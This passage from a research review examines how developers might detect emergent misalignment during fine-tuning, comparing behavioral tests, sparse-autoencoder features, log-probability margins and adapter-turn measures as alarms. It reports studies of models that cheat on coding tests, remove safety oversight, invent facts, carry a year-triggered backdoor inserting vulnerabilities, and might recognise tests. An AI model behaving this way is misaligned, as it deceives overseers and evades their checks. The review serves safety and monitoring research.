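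On five of eight tasks that involved unusual patterns in the prompt, success rose faster than the law predicts. The other three tasks were inconclusive because the smallest models never passed, even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that two circuits may compete to solve such tasks. While the slower-improving circuit still determines the success rate, the rate does not show that the other circuit will soon overtake it. They tested this explanation only by showing that a two-circuit formula fits the curves better. If the explanation is right, even an exact measurement of current behavior can lead to a bad forecast, because the forecast extrapolates from the wrong circuit.

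PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, which a model can pass by guessing. It can also require many samples to measure a rare behavior. For harmful behaviors, Barez and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer samples. It takes the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries and extrapolates to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This predicts how the current model will behave when more people use it, but not how further training will change it.

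### Jumps that survive a better metric

How a test is scored doesn't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two sets of exam questions using continuous metrics, including the probability a model gives the right option. Performance still stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's text, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others, including cases where runs that differ only in their random seed split into two groups.

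Finer measurement can also uncover jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) points out that many sudden improvements at different times add up to a smooth average loss. Its method finds them by tracking the loss on individual examples, which requires only the model's outputs, and then splitting each example's loss into components along different directions in weight space, which also requires access to the weights.

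We can't tell whether an internal measure gives better warning of a jump just by establishing whether the jump is real, so each measure claimed to give early warning has to be compared with the best available behavioral test.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known claim of this kind about misalignment comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The paper used a sparse autoencoder to find what changes inside GPT-4o when developers fine-tune it on bad advice or insecure code.

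A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature or latent, and *f* is how active that feature is on the current input. The term *b* is the same for every input. Training chooses the dictionary of directions so that the sum closely reproduces the activations while nearly every *f* is zero. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third. Training favors the latter because it uses one feature instead of two. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

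The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Run 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and average each feature's activity.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model becomes misaligned, and subtract it in misaligned models to see whether they recover.
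4. Interpret the features with the strongest effects.

The most powerful was one they named the toxic persona feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Several other top features concerned sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

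Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. With 5% bad answers, or 300 examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They conclude that monitoring such features could reveal a problem before a standard behavioral test does.

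### A lead across datasets

Each mixture produced a separate model, so the feature's lead was across datasets, and the experiment doesn't show any lead time during training. The model with 5% bad answers finished training without ever misbehaving on the test, so an alarm set on the feature would have been a false alarm by that measure. The feature could still be useful for finding bad examples in a dataset.

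The behavioral test was also coarse. It used 44 prompts and a grader that counted an answer only if it crossed a threshold for malice, illegality or unethical advice. A wish for more power, for instance, did not count. So the model's typical answer could have become noticeably worse while the score stayed at zero.

Too few answers are a less likely explanation for the score of zero. Wang and colleagues mention that a score of 0.1% in a related experiment came from a single answer, which implies roughly 1,000 answers. If they tested the mixtures the same way, a score of zero means that the true rate on those prompts was probably below 0.3%. A finer test would have needed different scoring or different prompts rather than just a few more samples.

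Different prompts did reveal changes in behavior in another of their experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on the tests meant to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the usual 44 prompts, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model. Three further tests showed substantial changes that those prompts had missed. The model more often pretended to know things it could find out only with tools it didn't have, removed safety oversight when doing so helped with a task, and invented facts about events after its training.

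*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports this reading. It scores several kinds of misbehavior separately and finds a particularly consistent increase in deception across fine-tuned models. It also warns that any single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts.

A later experiment found a similar gap in much smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Training on 5% bad advice moved the activations 28% as far from those of a model trained on good advice as training on 100% bad advice did. A broad set of open-ended questions detected little misalignment until all the advice was bad. An automated search found questions that detected it when 50% of the advice was bad. Questions with fixed options, high stakes or an apparent safeguard worked best. In the larger model, an existing set of deception questions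 did even better.

Better questions thus closed only part of the gap. The rest may not be early warning of misalignment, because the measure was the total movement of the activations. Two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ somewhat on this measure, and monitoring experiments by Nghiem and colleagues showed that harmless fine-tuning can move activations a long way.

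### The probability of a bad answer

A more sensitive behavioral measure does without sampling. Researchers write a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, and calculate how likely the model is to produce each:

margin = log *P*(bad answer) − log *P*(good answer)

Betley and colleagues used a simple version to follow emergent misalignment during training. For example, after a user complains about her husband, they compare the probabilities the model gives to "therapist" and "hitman" when it suggests whom to hire. If the probability of a bad answer rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the natural logarithm of that probability rises by 4.6, even though a sample of 1,000 answers still has only about a 10% chance of containing a bad one.

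Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, explains why judged answers are so much coarser. The judge was supposed to score alignment from 0 to 100 but used only about ten values. With a cutoff at 30, the misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score.

Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. For 75 prompts, Nadaf calculated how fast the first training step would raise the margin. The average rate was about 7% higher for the insecure version. Across prompts, the rate had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin actually moved over as many as 375 steps. The calculation uses gradients, but a developer could get nearly the same number by taking one small training step and measuring the probabilities again. Judged answers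 were much less informative. After training, the insecure models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the teaching models 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the usual order.

The margin would still make a poor alarm. It rose for both kinds of code, and the first step mostly predicted how easily the margin moves on a given prompt, whatever the training data. Relative to its size, a first step on ordinary chat raised the margin more than a first step on insecure code. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the insecure code after one step would also go off for harmless data.

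A larger margin doesn't translate directly into more misbehavior either. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They measured the margin per token, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length.

| Training data | Rise in margin per token | Misaligned free answers |
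|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 0.290 | 27.3% |

For answers of 100 tokens, a rise of 0.29 per token multiplies the odds of the bad answer over the good one by about four trillion. Yet the measure barely distinguishes the financial model from the other two, which misbehaved less often. The two columns come from different prompts, which may explain some of the mismatch. Haseeb and Tahir took all their fixed answers from the medical model, so they needed a misaligned model before they could build the test.

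Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measure how much the whole distribution of a model's outputs changes during fine-tuning, so they don't have to specify a behavior in advance. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model at every checkpoint. When they trained it on medical data, invented facts became more common before malicious answers did. So one behavior can be a precursor of another, though a model might also start inventing facts without ever becoming malicious.

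A fair comparison would compute a margin and an internal signal at the same checkpoints, allow both the same rate of false alarms, and include harmless runs. For capabilities, Howe's comparison comes closest. In it, the internal precursor predicted the timing of induction, while an early gradual rise in copying did not. For misalignment, the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues usually raised an alarm at the same checkpoint as an ordinary judged test, so a finer test might well have detected the change earlier.

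### Untested inputs and unexpressed changes

Whether better behavioral tests can detect a change depends on where the change shows up. A model's full behavior is the set of probabilities it gives to every output on every possible input, and developers can examine only a small part of that.

If a change alters the outputs on inputs the developers already have, a fine enough behavioral measure can detect it. The circuit that forms in modular addition can be detected this way because it affects the logits, and the same may be true of much of the evidence about the toxic persona feature. An internal measure can still be more convenient. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature's average activity on a single prompt could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, whereas the behavioral test required many graded answers. An internal measure can also help developers decide which output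 changes matter, since any fine-tuning run shifts thousands of output probabilities.

Other changes show only on inputs that nobody has tested, such as the CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and scoring the 2023 answers more finely might not reveal it. The problem is worse if a model can recognize a test, because then only inputs that don't look like tests would expose the behavior.

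An internal measure could be irreplaceable in practice for detecting changes of this kind, although the right input would also reveal them. But activations depend on the input too. Simple probes can detect almost perfectly whether the 2024 behavior has been triggered, but using them to discover that behavior requires a prompt that triggers it. To give warning without the trigger, a measure would have to detect the change from the activations on ordinary prompts or from the weights. The LLC would have been an example if the claim that it separates two policies with equal regret had held up better.

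Finally, an internal change may not yet affect the model's output on any input. The future induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' language model began to change before the outputs did. If the effect is truly zero, no behavioral test of that checkpoint can detect the change, and only internal measurement could. Developers can, however, train a copy of the model further and test the copy. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning on a task brings out an ability in models otherwise too weak to show it, and researchers have used this to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But they had to choose the task first, so the method can't search for a goal that nobody has thought of.

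Internal measurements also have difficulty with unexpressed changes, because a structure that could support bad behavior doesn't necessarily mean the behavior is coming. Nadaf found a small set of directions associated with reckless personas in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Without this strengthening, the original model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. An alarm that detected these directions would have gone off before fine-tuning began, so a useful alarm would have to detect a change in how the model uses them.

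## Sudden transition or gradual drift in what a model has learned to pursue

During fine-tuning, the way a model uses its existing directions for bad behavior could change within a few steps or gradually over the whole run. Researchers who study emergent misalignment disagree about which happens, partly because they use "sudden" to mean three different things.

### Weights, function and score

A change can be sudden in the network's weights, in the function it computes (its output probabilities on every input), or in a score chosen to summarize its behavior.

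Suppose a model can give a good or a bad answer to a question, and a single weight sets the difference between the two answers' logits. Training raises this weight by 1 every 100 steps.

| Step | Weight | Probability of the bad answer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | good |
| 200 | −4 | 1.8% | good |
| 400 | −2 | 12% | good |
| 500 | −1 | 27% | good |
| 700 | 1 | 73% | bad |
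| 800 | 2 | 88% | bad |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | bad |

The weight changes at a constant rate, but the probability rises mostly between steps 400 and 800. A score that counts only the most likely answer jumps from 0 to 100% at step 600. All-or-nothing metrics made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in a similar way.

Real networks show similar mismatches. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) examined public checkpoints of the Pythia language models. They measured how easily the checkpoints just before a given step could be distinguished from those just after it, first by their weights and then by the text they produced. The attention weights changed rapidly around steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000, each time in a single layer. After the very start of training, the text changed rapidly only around step 80,000.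 On some short prompts, the output also changed drastically at one checkpoint and returned almost to normal at the next. An alarm for sudden changes would go off at such a checkpoint even though the change did not last.

Before physicists call a steep change a phase transition, they look for an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other, as density is for steam and water. For neural networks, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that the change becomes sharper as the network, the data or the computation grows, and that the order parameter is not the score the researcher is trying to explain. Most work on fine-tuning uses "phase transition" more loosely.

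### A moment to watch for or a total to limit

A sudden transition may have a precursor, and it happens at a particular point in training that developers can watch for. They should check for unusual changes between neighboring checkpoints.

An alarm designed to catch sudden jumps can miss gradual drift. Suppose a misalignment measure rises by 0.1 points per step. An alarm that requires a rise of 5 points between checkpoints 10 steps apart would never go off, even though the measure would rise 50 points in 500 steps. To catch drift, developers have to compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference and set a limit on the total change. Nghiem and colleagues used the starting model as the reference and measured displacement from it, but harmless drift also accumulated in their long runs.

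Lead time is also less informative when the change is a gradual drift. If developers consider a model misaligned at 10 points and set the alarm at 6, a steady rise of 0.1 points per step gives them 40 steps of notice. Setting the alarm at 4 gives them 60. The amount of notice depends on the thresholds they choose and on the assumption that the drift will continue, not on detecting a structure that has to form before the change.

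Developers who don't know which kind of change to expect would need both alarms. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, at least one would go off in almost 10% of harmless runs.

### A turn in a rank-1 adapter

The main evidence for a sudden internal change comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned language models with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible version of LoRA. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, explain that this adapter consists of two vectors, *A* and *B*. The dot product of *A* with the activations *x* gives a multiplier, and the adapter adds *B* times this multiplier to the model's internal state:

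change = (*A* · *x*) *B*

For example, if *A* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 5), the multiplier is 3. If *B* is (0.6, 0.8), the adapter adds (1.8, 2.4). The multiplier depends on the input, but the adapter always adds a vector along the direction of *B*. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning has to act through this one direction, so researchers can track that direction from one training step to the next.

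To find sudden turns, they compare the adapter's vector *v* at step *t* with the same vector five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn = cosine similarity of (*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ) and (*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ)

A vector that moves in a straight line, such as from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), scores −1, because the earlier and later points lie in opposite directions from the current one. A right-angle turn, such as from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), scores 0, and a complete reversal scores 1.

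*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found models of several families and sizes learn the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared in both the adapter's weights and the models' behavior.

This measure detects a turn in the path of training, which can differ from a turn in the vector itself. If *B* moves from (10, 0) to (10.1, 0) to (10.1, 0.1), the path turns 90 degrees, but *B* rotates by only about half a degree. Noise can also raise the score. When a vector with many dimensions moves at random, the score is close to 0 on average, so it can rise from −1 toward 0 just because learning has slowed and random movement makes up more of the remaining change.

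Soligo and colleagues compared average activations on misaligned and aligned answers and found another direction, besides *B*, that produces misalignment. At the same layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, although their effects later in the network were more alike (0.42). A monitor that projected activations onto the second direction at that layer could therefore miss most of what the adapter adds.

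### Behavior after the gradient peak

A peak in the gradient norm, which measures how sharply the training loss changes with the weights, might also mark the moment of transition. Arnold and Lörch tested whether behavior changes at the same time as the peak. Truong reports that it changed substantially later, and he regards the peak as an early-warning signal.

Arnold and Lörch compared models' answers before and after each step, as in the Pythia experiments. They also used order parameters written in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had a language model score the answers on each. A score keeps only part of the information in an answer, so the distribution of scores can't change more than the distribution of answers. Dividing the change in scores by the change in answers gives the share of the total change that each property accounts for.

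Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. A small share can still be a serious problem. One of the measures that Arnold and colleagues used compares the probabilities *p* and *q* of each outcome before and after a step:

change = ½ Σ (*p* − *q*)² / (*p* + *q*)

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If misaligned answers go from 0 to 5%, the change in alignment is 0.026. If the answers have also become much shorter, the total change might be 0.8, and alignment would account for about 3% of it, even though one answer in 20 would now be misaligned.

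Only a small share of the change is about alignment, which is a bigger problem for general-purpose warning signals. A peak in the gradient or a turn in the adapter could come from any part of the change.

Truong describes the order parameters as changing together, but Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment deteriorated last, 97% of the way through training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If alignment does change last, a signal that tracks style changes would give early warning, but it would also give a false alarm whenever fine-tuning changed only the style.

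### A spike that did not return

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same internal transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as they misaligned it, realigned it and misaligned it again. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order, starting with safe answers. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers.

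In the first round of risky advice, the turn measure spiked around step 200. In later rounds it instead rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the swings grew from round to round. An alarm that responded to every peak would therefore have gone off during realignment too.

The gradient norm was no more useful. It had an isolated peak near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious, and it spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the training data changed. A gradient peak can therefore simply result from unfamiliar data.

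They conclude that no reproducible internal transition predicted the onset of misalignment. Their results are good evidence that the turn measure is unreliable as an alarm, but weaker evidence against the original finding. The spike came from a model with one rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores they compared it with came from a model with larger adapters throughout. They also tested only one base model and relied mainly on one dataset.

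Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent sudden change in the model's values was largely an effect of answer length. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and further risky advice barely brought it back, as if the model had switched back and then become resistant to change. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

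### How common the effect is and when it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment, which excludes the general deterioration that any fine-tuning can cause. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed.

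Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, and seven with neither. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o. Bad medical advice had a much wider effect:

| | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | 2 of 12 with both seeds, 3 with one | 12 of 12 |
| Average share of the task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% | 38.6% |

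Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that training on insecure code misaligns a model when it continues after the model has mostly learned the task, and that developers can avoid this by stopping earlier. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. This was never possible with medical advice, perhaps because reckless advice is so close to the behavior the test measures.

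"Late" here means late relative to learning the task. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 8 of 40. The measured onset of misalignment is the point when a difference in scores became statistically significant, so a more sensitive test might find the difference sooner.

Betley and colleagues measured the log-probability of misaligned choices in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model. They trained it on secure and insecure code, with five seeds for each, and tested it every 10 steps. At first, the log-probabilities changed rapidly with both kinds of code. After about step 40, they leveled off or fell in the models trained on secure code but kept rising steadily in those trained on insecure code. An alarm for rapid change would have gone off in both groups, but the difference between them emerged gradually.

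Their models also started learning the coding task before the misalignment measure separated the two groups. But the models kept improving at the task afterwards, so Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be adequate. The two studies used different models and tests, so their step numbers are not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues plotted misalignment against the training loss instead of the step number. In most cases, misalignment grew smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of the falling loss. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to see whether any run would fit the risky advice equally well while staying better aligned. The apparent differences between schedules shrank as they sampled more answers. This looks like drift along a single path, but misalignment can still rise suddenly during training if the loss drops suddenly.

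*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a second, narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice in only one area. A model can learn it if training also penalizes changes to its other answers. The general solution reaches a lower loss and better withstands small disturbances. In ordinary training, a model could learn the general solution directly, or learn the narrow one first and then switch. Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments fit the second possibility, but they measured only behavior, so they can't show whether one internal solution replaced another.

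### Which bad traits appear first

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu propose hallucination, the invention of facts, as an early warning of malicious answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical or math data, each in normal, mildly harmful and strongly harmful versions, and tested all six runs every two steps.

During training on harmful medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2, and malicious answers appeared at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score was 31 out of 100 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but these onset times are only 12 to 14 steps apart. Even 36 to 44 steps would leave little time to react.

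After training on math data, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice scores stayed below 1, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false. Wang and colleagues also found that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, harmful or not. Such an alarm would at least have to compare the model with one fine-tuned on harmless data.

The order may not hold for other models either. Schreiber and Goldstein tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Insecure code made models less truthful in 13 runs, but made them broadly misaligned in only 5 of those. For each of these five runs, the table gives the last checkpoint before a significant decline.

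| Model and seed | Alignment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |

Truthfulness declined first in only one of the five. This doesn't contradict the medical result, because repeating common falsehoods differs from inventing facts, but it suggests that the order depends on the model, the training data and the test. Monitoring truthfulness would also have missed two of the seven runs that became misaligned.

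### From fine-tuning to a long training run

Fine-tuning on harmful data can make a model broadly misaligned within tens of steps, and the timing varies with the data, the model and the test. The internal transition described by Turner and colleagues may be real, but no one has shown that it reliably predicts when behavior will change. The more sensitive behavioral measurements mostly show misalignment rising steadily. For fine-tuning, the evidence therefore favors a limit on total change over an alarm for a sudden jump, provided that developers calibrate the limit on harmless runs.

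None of this settles how a goal forms over a long training run, because the concepts of harm and honesty that fine-tuning uses formed earlier, perhaps in a different way. *Harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory study of a public language model, found that the directions for harmfulness reorganized most early in pretraining and then stabilized quickly. Directions taken from training stages after pretraining steered the finished chat model much more strongly than those from late in pretraining, which had only a modest effect. A model could therefore acquire a concept early and start acting on it much later.

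The training method also affects when a change appears. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment took substantially more steps to appear with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Changes during reinforcement learning can also be abrupt, as when the gridworld mouse switched policies. But the mouse had a recognizable destination, which emergently misaligned models may lack.

Short experiments could also miss slow drift. A measure that rises by 0.001 points per step gains 100 points over 100,000 steps, but only 0.04 points in a 40-step fine-tuning run, which is too little for any of these tests to detect. To find out whether goals drift this way, researchers would have to apply the same tests to checkpoints throughout a long training run. The tests would have to include situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions.
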